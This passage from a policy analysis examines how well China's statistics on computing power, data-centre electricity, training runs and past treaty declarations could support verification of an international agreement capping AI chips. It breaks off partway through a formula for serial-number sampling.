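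A motive to pad the figures is not evidence that anyone has done so, though, and the pressure seems weaker than it was with GDP. CAICT's ranking seems to rely on sales by server makers, so a province couldn't improve its place by sending the ministry a larger number. The central government's new target of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030 is also easy to reach at the current pace, since it requires growth of about 37% a year from September 2026 and the official series had just grown by 146%.

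Owners of smuggled chips, by contrast, have an incentive to underreport. Listing banned Nvidia chips in an official return creates a record that could expose the supplier, so a company may report fewer chips or none. If local governments overstate while these companies underreport, the two errors would partly cancel in the national total. The official figure could then come close to the outside estimates even though many of the returns behind it were wrong.

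## Reported energy use and training runs

China's totals for computing power rate every chip at its peak speed, including chips nobody has switched on. Electricity use depends on what the machines do, so it looks like a good check on a declared stock of chips. A state might also have to declare its training runs. The Chinese government publishes no statistics on training runs, but some Chinese developers have described theirs in enough detail for outsiders to test the numbers.

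### How much electricity Chinese data centres use

China's computing centres used 170 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, or 1.6% of the country's total, according to the latest official figure. The National Energy Administration (NEA), China's energy regulator, announced the figure in Shenzhen in May 2026, according to Liao (2026), in *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时* ("computing centres used 170 billion kilowatt-hours last year"). The agency expects them to use about 800 TWh in 2030. The 2025 figure comes from a new yearly report on AI and energy, according to Global Times' *China has 42 intelligent computing clusters with 10,000-card scale* (2026), but it covers computing centres in general, so it includes electricity used for a bank's database as well as for a cluster of AI chips.

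The NEA also has a narrower series for "internet data services", which used 49.4 TWh in the first half of 2026, up 44% on a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's power use rises as AI, high-tech industries drive demand* (2026). That implies about 34 TWh in the first half of 2025. Even if use in the second half of 2025 matched that of early 2026, the total for 2025 would be only 84 TWh, half of the NEA's other figure. Both figures could be right, because the narrower series probably sorts customers by industry and so counts a carmaker's own data centre as car manufacturing. But a state that had to declare its "data-centre electricity" could in good faith choose either series, even though one total is twice the other.

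Older official figures for data-centre electricity use are harder to reconcile. Yuan (2025), in *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*, found a figure of 200 TWh for 2020 in a state newspaper article that the State Council reposted. A later government figure, for 2022, was 77 TWh. Demand is unlikely to have fallen by more than half while companies were building data centres across the country, so either at least one figure was wrong or the two covered different things.

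Foreign estimates for recent years are both above and below the NEA's 170 TWh. Yuan cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of 200 TWh, which Bloomberg reported in early 2025. Two others are lower. The IEA put the world's data centres at 415 TWh in 2024 and China's share at 25%, or about 104 TWh. Its model is based mainly on server shipments, as is CAICT's estimate of computing power. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* reports "substantial uncertainty" even about present consumption. *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, by Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues, gives the consultancy Rystad Energy's forecast of 289 TWh in 2030, after growth of 19% a year. That implies about 121 TWh for 2025.

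| Source | Year | Electricity (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Article reposted by the State Council | 2020 | 200 |
| Later government figure | 2022 | 77 |
| IEA | 2024 | About 104 |
| Goldman Sachs | Early 2025 | 200 |
| Rystad Energy | 2025 | About 121 (implied) |
| NEA, internet data services | 2025 | At most about 84 (implied) |
| NEA, all computing centres | 2025 | 170 |

Tang's *4 trends to better understand China’s data centers and their electricity demand* reports that Greenpeace looked at 25 large Chinese technology companies and found that they usually publish their total energy use without separating out their data centres. But more detailed data exist in China. Huanqiu reports that electricity use at 307 data centres in Guangdong rose by 18.5% in the first four months of 2026, and that Shenzhen's data centres used 273 million kilowatt-hours in 27 days of May. Calculating those figures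 requires readings from individual sites, so a site-by-site declaration of energy use looks feasible.

Grid meters would still miss electricity that never passes through the public grid. China's energy plan for 2026–2030 encourages direct supplies of renewable power to computing centres, according to Dialogue Earth. Huanqiu reports that new rules let wind and solar farms serve several customers over a dedicated line, with computing facilities among the priorities. In the United States, some developers are building their own gas-fired plants. The size of a site's power supply can also overstate how much electricity it uses. Developers often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first, and those with their own gas plants have to build 30 to 70% more capacity than they use, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

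### From electricity to a number of chips

To get from chips to electricity, one multiplies:

electricity per year = chips × power per chip × average load × 8,760 hours.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, according to a table of chips by Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Suppose that the rest of the server and the network add half as much again, for 1.05 kilowatts. Epoch AI puts cooling and other overheads at 20 to 50% on top of that, and an overhead of a third brings the total to 1.4 kilowatts. China's official total for June 2026 converts to about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, which at full load would use

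2.2 million × 1.4 kW × 8,760 hours ≈ 27 TWh a year.

This is 16% of the 170 TWh that the NEA reported for 2025, when China had fewer chips. The official electricity figure is therefore more than large enough to cover the official chip figure. But this is a very weak test, because 170 TWh would have powered almost 14 million H100s running at full load if China's computing centres had contained nothing else.

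The 1.4-kilowatt figure is also too low for much of China's hardware. Huawei's Ascend 910B delivers 376 TFLOPS in FP16 at 400 watts, against 989 TFLOPS for the H100. Matching one H100 therefore takes 2.6 Ascend 910Bs, which together draw about 1,050 watts. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling. The same calculation gives 1.2 kilowatts for a Google site in Nebraska, using figures from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026).

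Cooling adds more uncertainty. This overhead is measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity a whole site uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. According to Yuan, China's average was 1.48 at the end of a three-year efficiency plan that began in 2021, and the government wanted large data centres to reach 1.25 by 2025. An outsider who assumes a PUE of 1.25 for a site that runs at 1.48 will overestimate its computing equipment's electricity use by 18%. Operators have reason to report a low PUE because the government sets targets for it and Beijing's city government has paid data centres to improve theirs.

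The last unknown is how heavily the chips are used. Dagong Credit, a Chinese rating agency, says the market has temporary shortages of computing power while some capacity sits idle for long periods. Idle servers still draw some power, so electricity use falls proportionally less than computing does. The table shows how much electricity the same 2.2 million H100-equivalents would use under different assumptions, where half load means half of the maximum power draw.

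| Equipment | Power per H100-equivalent, with cooling (kW) | Full load (TWh a year) | Half load (TWh a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 1.4 | 27 | 13.5 |
| Huawei chips as at Horinger, PUE of 1.25 | 2.6 | 51 | 25 |
| Huawei chips as at Horinger, PUE of 1.48 | 3.1 | 60 | 30 |

An inspector would have to estimate the number of chips from the energy use. If a state truthfully declared 27 TWh for its AI data centres, it could have 1 million H100-equivalents (inefficient chips at full load) or 4.4 million (H100s at half load). Even this assumes that somebody has already separated AI's energy use from everything else. The NEA's and Rystad's figures for 2025 differ by 49 TWh, enough to run 4 million H100s at full load. A state could hide a very large number of chips within that difference without falsifying anything.

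Comparing supply with use revealed the missing coal, but it wouldn't help much here either. The coal gap reached 7.8% of reported consumption, while 27 TWh is about 0.25% of China's electricity.

Energy use is a much better check on a single building, where an inspector can find out which chips are inside and how much power the cooling draws. Frequent readings might also show what kind of work a site does. According to the IEA, the load in an AI data centre repeatedly swings by more than half its rated capacity within a second, which does not happen in traditional data centres. But a yearly total averages those swings away, and operators are starting to install batteries that smooth them.

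### What satellites have seen

Large data centres need large cooling systems, and most of that equipment stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers identify the type of cooling in satellite images, count the units and their fans, and use a model to estimate the power of the computers inside from those counts. They also use building permits and hardware specifications where they can get them. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* claims that this approach estimates capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins".

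Horinger is a good example of what the researchers can see. Land clearing began there in October 2023. In June 2025 they judged the first building operational, partly because some of its fans had left coloured smears in the image, as turning blades do. In March 2026 they saw water vapour over that building but none over Building 4, which still had a crane above it. By 12 May the fans on Building 4 were turning too, and cars were parked in front. A further building opened by August and roughly doubled the site's estimated computing power. Outsiders thus detected each expansion within months, whereas it took about six years to trace the banned gas CFC-11 to eastern China.

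However, the estimate for Horinger depends partly on Chinese reports. When Epoch AI estimates the number of chips in a building from its capacity, it multiplies by the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding district, about 76%. If the true share at this site were 95%, the estimate would rise from 81,000 H100-equivalents to about 101,000. The expected opening date of the next building also relies partly on a local government announcement.

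The estimate for a second site in Inner Mongolia involves more guesswork. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that the site has 221 megawatts of computing equipment and 123,000 H100-equivalents, assuming the chips are Huawei's 910C. It lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the "speculative" owner and user of the chips. It also assumes that operators need three months to install the servers after each building is constructed. If the chips were as efficient as those at Google's Nebraska site, the same power would support about 186,000 H100-equivalents, yet the roof and chillers could look the same with either chip.

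Coverage has grown quickly. By September 2026, Epoch AI's database included 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power (*AI data centers*, 2026). The two Inner Mongolian sites together hold only about 8% of China's official total for that month. The IEA also tracks data centres by satellite, and found that the capacity of those built specifically for AI had more than tripled in 18 months. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends imagery as one of several methods for monitoring future AI agreements, but its author had worked on Epoch AI's project, so the recommendation is not fully independent.

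Ordinary images can show that a building has chillers, but it is harder to tell from them how many of the machines inside are running. Thermal images may help. According to *AI and crypto data centers straining power grids worldwide*, thermal images taken by the British company SatVu showed which cooling and electrical systems were under load at a data centre in Rockdale, Texas. But the heat alone would not have revealed that the machines there were mining Bitcoin.

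### Testing DeepSeek's account of a training run

Training runs are even harder to observe, so outsiders mostly depend on what developers choose to publish. In the best-known Chinese disclosure, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules. The main stage, pre-training, took 2.664 million chip-hours, and later stages brought the total to 2.788 million. Assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million. Many people found this hard to believe for a model that could compete with the best American ones.

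There is a simple way to check it. A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the chip does roughly two operations per parameter (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. So

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives

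6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 343 TFLOPS per chip. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, 989 TFLOPS in BF16, a 16-bit format that AI developers often use. DeepSeek's chips would therefore have run at about 35% of their peak.

This rate is plausible. Blablová and Rahman cite benchmark tests in which H100s reach 70 to 75% of peak when they only multiply large tables of numbers, and a real training run also loses time moving data between chips. DeepSeek did part of the work in FP8, which is twice as fast as BF16, making the reported time easier to achieve. If the company had claimed only 500,000 hours, the chips would have had to run at 185% of their BF16 peak, or above 90% of their FP8 peak, so the claim would almost certainly have been false.

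A comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 supports the same conclusion. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that the largest version took 30.84 million H100 GPU hours to train, 11 times what DeepSeek reported for V3. But that version uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. The difference in model design therefore explains most of the gap in reported hours.

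*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached a similar result with its own formulas, which predict 2.9 × 10^24 operations and about 2.5 million hours. It estimated the cost at $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, because it assumed cheaper computing. The dollar figure, which got most of the attention, is therefore the least useful part of the disclosure for checking it.

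All of these calculations rely on DeepSeek's own token count. Anyone can count the parameters, because the company released the model, but the model doesn't record how much text it was trained on. If DeepSeek had really used 29.6 trillion tokens and 5.3 million hours, and halved both numbers in its report, the chips would still appear to have run at 35% of peak. The check can catch physically impossible or careless figures, but not a consistent set made up by someone who knows the formula. Re-running parts of the declared work, as some verification proposals would require, might catch that.

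### What one honest run would leave out

Even if every number in the V3 report is right, its $5.6 million cost figure covers very little of what DeepSeek did. The company says the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, and it also excludes the purchase of the chips. At the H100's original price of $44,000, 2,048 chips would have cost about $90 million, though that price is only a rough guide to what DeepSeek paid. People who quoted $5.6 million as the price of catching up with American laboratories misread the report.

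The dispute over which chips DeepSeek owns is harder to settle. In June 2025 an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large numbers of H100s despite the export ban. Nvidia replied that the company had used lawfully acquired H800s. The arithmetic can't resolve this, because the two chips have the same peak speed and differ mainly in how fast they exchange data. DeepSeek would have had an obvious reason not to mention banned chips, but an official who wants stricter enforcement has a reason to believe that the company evaded the ban, and Nvidia has a reason to deny that its chips are smuggled. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the company's problem and that bans on chip shipments were, which is hard to reconcile with an unlimited supply of smuggled hardware.

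In 2026, a leaked transcript of remarks by Liang gave details of DeepSeek's computing resources and Huawei's systems. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* compared several of these claims with technical papers and supply-chain data. In September, TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, 78 times as many as V3's pre-training needed. The plan depends on how many chips Huawei can make. People familiar with the project said DeepSeek means to use the chips to answer users' requests and has no current plans to train models on them. An accurate declaration of training runs could therefore omit all of these chips. But the plans could change, and chips that serve users can often also train models.

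A training run like V3's is tiny compared with China's total computing capacity and energy use. The country's official stock of 2.2 million H100-equivalents could supply the run's 2.788 million chip-hours in about an hour and a quarter. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the run would have used about 3.9 million kilowatt-hours, or 0.002% of what the NEA reported for computing centres in 2025. The cluster needed only about 3 megawatts, compared with 42 for the first building at Horinger, so a satellite could hardly have singled it out. A run a hundred times as large would be easier to spot at the site, but it would still account for less than 0.25% of the national figure.

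DeepSeek's report is a company's account of its own work, so it is weak evidence of how truthfully the Chinese government would declare training runs. DeepSeek also published its token count and chip-hours voluntarily. Meta published the chip-hours for Llama 3.1, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not release the parameter counts, token counts and chip-hours of their leading models, so outsiders can't run the same check on those models.

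## Whether errors in domestic statistics predict errors in treaty declarations

Chinese officials compile the country's figures for GDP, coal, air quality and computing power, which makes these figures closer to a treaty declaration than DeepSeek's report on its training run is. But the figures are compiled for domestic use, so errors in them help predict errors in a declaration of AI chips only if officials who misreport to their own government would misreport in a similar way to a foreign one.

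### Why the record might carry over

Much the same officials would probably handle both domestic computing statistics and treaty declarations about chips. China already declares its chemical industry to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces a worldwide ban on such weapons. The office in charge of this belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which also publishes national totals for computing power. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023) describes further agencies in the provinces and in some cities and counties. If Beijing also gave MIIT the chip declarations, local officials would again supervise the companies while the ministry collected the figures.

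Some errors in domestic statistics would recur in treaty declarations regardless of intent. A company that doesn't know whether to rate its chips by their dense or sparse speed would be just as unsure on a treaty form, unless negotiators had settled the definition. Nobody inside China could publicly contradict the declared total, just as nobody there can now contradict the National Bureau of Statistics. China also stopped entering its fastest supercomputers in an international ranking as relations with Washington worsened, and it might leave a data centre out of a declaration for the same reason.

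How far a bad record should change anyone's mind depends on a comparison:

odds of hiding, given the record = odds before × (chance of such a record if the government would hide chips ÷ chance of it if the government would not).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst starts at even odds that China's central government is dishonest in its treaty declarations. She then learns that counties have padded their GDP figures. Counties may well do this whether or not the central government is honest with foreigners, so she puts the chance of padding at 90% if it is dishonest and 80% if it is honest. Her probability of dishonesty rises from 50% to only 53%. If she learned instead that the government had left a site off an earlier treaty declaration, she might put the chances of that omission at 40% and 5%, and her probability would rise to 89%. One proven omission from a treaty declaration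 should therefore count for more than a great deal of padded GDP.

### Why it might not

Treaty declarations have a different audience from domestic statistics. A county head who inflates GDP deceives superiors who have few other sources and may not mind, whereas a government that hides a data centre has to deceive foreign intelligence services, which have satellites, informants and strong reasons to look. Discovery could also end the agreement. But secrecy about military or industrial strength is more valuable against a rival state, so both the risk and the reward of hiding are greater.

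Treaty declarations would require far fewer people to report honestly than domestic statistics do. China's last economic census covered 33 million legal entities, but the country had only 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each in June 2026. Central officials could visit all 52 in a few weeks. These visits would be less useful for finding smuggled chips, which may be held in small batches by owners who hide them.

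Beijing also wants accurate figures for its own use. If local governments exaggerate their computing capacity, it can't send work to idle computing centres or judge how badly American export controls hurt. It took air-quality monitoring away from local governments for a similar reason. Better domestic data would remove accidental errors from a treaty declaration, but a government that knows exactly how many chips it has could still hide some of them.

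### Which way the errors would run

Most of the known exaggeration in Chinese statistics occurred where a target rewarded large numbers. Under a ceiling on AI chips, every chip on the list would bring the state closer to its limit. A simple model shows what past exaggeration can and can't predict. Suppose an official gains r for each unit he adds to the true figure, and the expected cost of a lie of size x is (c/2)x², so that big lies cost disproportionately more. His net gain is

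rx − (c/2)x²,

which is largest when x = r/c.

An official overstates under a growth target, where the reward for reporting a higher number (r) is positive, and understates under a cap, where r is negative. A record of inflated GDP indicates the size of r relative to the deterrent against lying (c), but not the sign of r after the policy changes. An official who overstated by 20% under a target would understate by 20% under a cap with equal stakes and equal checks, or by 5% if inspections made the deterrent four times as strong.

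Evidence of a willingness to hide things therefore has to come from cases where someone gained from a low number. In China, supposedly closed mines kept producing coal, cities understated their readings of airborne dust, power companies faked coal samples, and someone in eastern China made the banned gas CFC-11 without reporting it. These cases are better evidence than inflated GDP figures. As far as outsiders can tell, though, companies and local officials did the hiding, and they often deceived the central government too. Under an AI cap, the central government, which exposed most of the past falsification, would itself gain from a low total and so would have much less reason to look for false reports.

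Exaggeration could also do harm at the start of an agreement if the parties cap each state's stock at the number of chips it first declares. A state that has 1.8 million chips and declares 2.2 million could then add 400,000 without exceeding its cap. Inspectors could catch this more easily than hidden chips, since they would only have to ask to see the chips the state claims to own.

### What China declares to other countries

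China's reports to other countries are more direct evidence than its domestic statistics, though the duties behind them vary a great deal.

| Subject | What China owes | What it has given | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical industry | Yearly declarations, binding | Every year | Inspectors, mainly at declared plants |
| Biological research | Yearly forms, a political commitment | Every year since 1989 | Other governments, without inspections |
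| Nuclear sites | Access to sites it offers | Three sites on the 2019 list | Inspectors, at those sites |
| Civil plutonium | Yearly figures, a voluntary commitment | Nothing for 2017–2024 | Other governments, without inspections |
| Subsidies | Regular notifications, binding | Late and partial lists | Other governments, through questions |
| Greenhouse gases | Periodic inventories | Inventories for some years | Expert reviewers, on paper |

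The chemical declarations are the fullest. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their relevant chemicals and facilities every year, and OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) covers plans for the coming year as well as past activity. By its own account, China has always filed on time. For 2022 it declared 1,450 plant sites, of which 1,390 were large enough for inspection, about 28% of the world total. According to China's State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), inspectors had made 701 visits to China by the end of 2024, more than to any other member. Of these, 508 were to civilian industry, and most of the others concerned chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), from China's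 Ministry of Foreign Affairs, puts the total at 710 by March 2025.

That is a lot of inspections but thin coverage. The number of visits to industry rose by 33 between April 2023 and the end of 2024, or about 20 a year. If inspectors chose among the 1,390 sites at random, each would have a 1.4% chance of a visit in any year, and

chance of at least one visit in ten years = 1 − (1 − 0.014)^10 ≈ 13%.

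Inspectors give riskier plants more attention, so the figure is too low for the plants that matter most. With the same 20 visits a year, inspectors could visit each of China's 52 largest AI facilities about every two and a half years.

The Chinese foreign ministry says every inspection has confirmed China's compliance, but American assessments are a more useful test because Washington would have reason to publicise a false declaration. The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) says the United States "cannot certify" that China has met its obligations. This is milder than its finding against Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria, which it certifies as violators. The United States is concerned that Chinese military scientists are studying toxins and drugs such as fentanyl that might serve as weapons, but it does not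 accuse China of leaving plants off its declarations. When it suspected Burma of doing so, it published photographs of the plant in the 2022 edition of the report.

There is no public sign that China has made a false declaration about its chemical industry, although the United States also keeps a classified version of its report. China was less forthcoming in talks. It postponed a 2020 meeting on American concerns for unspecified "technical reasons" and cancelled the replacement planned for early 2022, but the two sides discussed the matter in Washington in November 2023.

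The record on biological weapons is worse, if the American account is right. The Biological Weapons Convention bans such weapons but has no inspectors, so its members have agreed to exchange yearly forms about their laboratories and past programmes. China has submitted one every year since 1989, a better record than most members have; only a little over 110 of the 186 submitted one in 2024. But the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) assesses that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, with production at two facilities, in Beijing and Lingbao. China joined the convention in 1984 but has never mentioned either facility or any such programme in its forms. It has also left out research on marine toxins at Chinese institutions.

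This would be the most relevant omission in China's record, because the central government made the declaration itself and presumably knew the truth. However, the unclassified report comes from a rival and gives little of the evidence behind its conclusions. An analyst who finds it convincing should raise her estimate of hidden AI sites much more than one who has only read about Liaoning's GDP.

China has much weaker safeguards obligations for nuclear material than most countries. States without nuclear weapons must place all their peaceful nuclear material under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. The IAEA uses these accounts and inspections to check that none of the material goes into bombs. China and the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states only offer sites voluntarily. China did so under the IAEA's *Agreement of 20 September 1988* and later added a protocol. According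 to Law.asia's *Voluntary offer, formulation of terms under IAEA safeguards*, a site may go on the list of offered sites when a foreign supplier requests it and the Chinese authorities agree.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has written that China "voluntarily placed its civilian nuclear facilities" under safeguards, which a reader could take to mean all of them. According to the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA's 2019 list included only three in China, which were a power reactor, a research reactor and an enrichment plant. China's short list was not unusual, since the United States had only a single storage facility on it. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the IAEA's conclusion that safeguarded material in "selected facilities" in all five nuclear-weapon states had stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards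 under the agreed rules. China's declarations for those sites may be correct, but they can't be judged for completeness because China never agreed to list everything.

China has stopped reporting its civil plutonium. In 1997 it told the IAEA that it would follow guidelines under which several states publish their holdings each year. It declared 13.8 kilograms for the end of 2010 and 40.9 for the end of 2016, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries*. In its last note, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017), China still called the reporting a "commitment". As of 2 March 2026, it had sent no declarations for 2017 through 2024, according to the panel's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026).

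China's declared civil stock of 40.9 kilograms could not have revealed much. Outside experts put China's weapon-grade plutonium at 2.9 tonnes, give or take 0.6, so the uncertainty alone was about 15 times the declared civil stock. The missing reports matter more if the civil stock has since grown, which those reports would show. Other states withhold data too. The United States skipped its plutonium report for 2023, and that year it also stopped giving Russia the twice-yearly data required by the New START nuclear treaty, in response to Russian violations. As far as anyone knows, the plutonium figures China did report were true. If an AI agreement made reporting compulsory, a missing report would be a breach that every party could see at once, but a false entry might go unnoticed.

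Trade and climate reports had weaker checks than the chemical declarations. Members of the World Trade Organization must notify one another of their subsidies. For years, China's notifications were late and left out most support from local governments. Other members can ask questions or submit lists of subsidies they think are missing, but nobody inspects a ministry's accounts. Under the UN climate treaty, China long had lighter duties than rich countries, and it submitted emissions inventories only for scattered years. The official inventory for 2005 was higher than an independent estimate, but China had no ceiling on its total emissions at the time and so had little reason to understate them.

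China reports more fully on its chemical industry, where declarations are mandatory and inspectors visit, than on plutonium or germ warfare. Inspections may not explain the difference, because most of the chemical plants make ordinary commercial products, while the other two subjects are sensitive. AI chips are sensitive too, so China might report on them less fully even with inspections.

### The Soviet Union and Greece

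The Soviet Union is a useful comparison because it made declarations about one sensitive kind of weapon under inspection and broke its promises about another that was not inspected. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the missile treaties were verified. Under the earliest treaties, each side relied on satellites and presumably spies. Under later ones, the Soviet Union and the United States also told each other the number, types and locations of all the weapons that the treaties limited, then checked those lists by satellite and on site. Baker knows of no major failure in the strongest of these systems, which detected the few known attempts at serious violation. That record would not include any violation that went undiscovered.

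In the same years, the Soviet Union was running a biological weapons programme, although it had joined the ban on such weapons in 1975. An American government report to Congress addressed the Soviet breach in January 1984, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed the programme in April 1992. The yearly forms did not reveal it, and the State Department calls Russia's later forms "incomplete and misleading".

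The Soviet government made both sets of promises, so a general tendency towards honesty or dishonesty can't explain the difference. Inspection is the obvious explanation, but the weapons also differed in how easy they were to identify. A missile silo is large and hard to mistake for anything else, while equipment that grows anthrax can look much like equipment that makes vaccine. Lying about missiles would therefore have been harder even without inspectors. A big data centre is also easy to recognise, but it is harder to tell what work its chips are doing.

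Inspecting declared sites was not enough either. Baker reports that the IAEA's older safeguards focused on these sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Governments responded by strengthening the system, and in 1997 the IAEA drew up a protocol that gives inspectors access to more information and places.

Greece is the clearest case of bad domestic statistics leading to bad declarations. European Union members report their budget deficits to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and EU rules cap those deficits at 3% of GDP. Greece understated its deficit for years. In late 2009 a newly elected government announced that the deficit would be several times what its predecessor had forecast. Eurostat had questioned Greek figures before, but it lacked the power to audit the underlying accounts until EU governments granted it in 2010.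 Greece had a free press and competitive elections, which shows that democracies can also misreport figures that are subject to a limit.

Errors in Greece's national accounts also carried over into its reports to Eurostat because both used the same figures. Errors in Chinese statistics would predict errors in China's chip declarations equally well if officials copied the figures from one to the other, but Chinese law is an obstacle to this.

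### Why the returns can't become declarations

China's yearly survey of data resources already collects some of what an agreement might require. Centrally owned groups report their computing power and estimate next year's, and national laboratories report how much they own and how much they rent. An official who had to produce a chip inventory quickly would be tempted to start from those responses.

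Article 28 of the Statistics Law, which the National Data Administration (国家数据局) quotes in its survey rules, forbids releasing survey returns that identify a respondent or allow someone to infer who it is, so removing company names would not be enough. If a county has only one large data centre, the county total would reveal that company's figures, and the statistics office may not release it. The law also bans non-statistical use, which seems to rule out giving the returns to the Chinese officials who prepare a declaration, even if those officials never showed them to a foreigner. Article 11 requires statisticians to protect state and commercial secrets. Some returns would be hard to match to a site anyway, because under the survey's instructions secret defence factories enter their public name instead of their code designation.

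A separate law could solve most of this, and China has written one before. It issued regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, two years before it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, and followed them with a list of chemicals and detailed rules. Officials license the production and trade of these chemicals and the construction of plants that make them, and an online system collects data for the declarations. Companies could report their AI chips under similar rules, on forms that specify the number format and give each site its own entry. The legislature could also amend Article 28, but it would have less reason to if new rules sufficed.

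If the statistical return and the treaty declaration were separate forms, errors in the first would not automatically pass into the second. But inspectors could not demand a company's confidential return and compare it with what the state had declared. Confidentiality may also keep some companies honest in their returns, because a company with smuggled chips has a little less to fear from a statistician who is not allowed to pass its answers on. If the company also had to list its chips for foreign inspectors, it would want the two numbers to agree, and the easiest way would be to leave the smuggled chips out of both.

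## Which parts of AI verification proposals depend on state-reported data

A false state declaration would severely weaken some checks on AI chips and barely affect others. If inspectors choose which chips to examine from the state's own list, they will never examine a chip the state left off. They may quickly notice the omission if they start instead from a foreign supplier's sales records. Most published proposals for verifying AI agreements combine the two approaches, so the effect of a false declaration depends on how each proposal does so.

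### What the state would supply

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty to be led by the United States and China. The treaty would halt work towards AI far more capable than people, which they believe could cause human extinction. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. States would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) in a declared facility. Each state would submit a register of these clusters within 120 days of the treaty taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips and, where available, their serial numbers.

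The register resembles the chip accounts that Baker outlined in 2023, though in his version states would also report the machines that make the chips. He wanted to show that methods from nuclear arms control could work for AI, not to recommend them.

A list of chips doesn't show what they are used for, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts with states declaring the models, data and code behind any use of thousands of chips over several months. Other states would check that these declarations are true and that no large use has gone undeclared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers much of the same material but puts more emphasis on locating the chips.

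A government could use five of the ten methods that Wasil and colleagues describe without data or permission from the country it suspects: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy data, customs records and financial records. The suspected state could counter each method. It could put a data centre underground and pump the heat into a lake, build it inside a power station, buy through shell companies, or use older or domestically made chips. Wasil and colleagues cite comparisons of China's reported GDP growth with its energy use as a precedent for energy monitoring. The precedent is not encouraging, because economists still disagree about China's growth rate and national electricity figures are far too coarse to reveal a hidden stock of chips.

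The table lists the main measures, with their readiness as the proposals describe it.

| Measure | What the state or operator supplies | Independent evidence | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial-number register | List of chips and sites | Inspectors look for randomly chosen chips | Usable now, given access |
| Supplier and factory records | Records of its own firms | Foreign firms' records, monitors at factories | Feasible, because few firms make the chips |
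| Site inspections | Access and floor plans | Inspectors' own counts | Usable now, given access |
| Power meters and network taps | Access and a description of the work | Readings from the devices | Unsolved technical problems |
| Re-running declared work | Code, data and models | Results on a computer both sides trust | No such computer yet |
| Location reports from chips | Chips with the right features | Signal delays to known servers | Two to five years for secure versions |
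| Whistleblowers and interviews | Access to staff | What staff reveal | Ready, but effectiveness unclear |
| Satellites and spies | Nothing | Images and intelligence | In use |

Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the methods they examined need years of research before anyone can use them, but that physical access can often replace the missing technology. For example, a person can count chips that can't yet report their location. This makes inspections the most useful measure in the near term, but inspectors have to know which buildings to enter.

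### Checking a list and looking beyond it

For chips that are on the list, inspectors need surprisingly little effort to catch a large lie. Baker suggests that they pick serial numbers at random and ask the operator to produce those chips. The number they need to check is roughly

chips to check = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − m),

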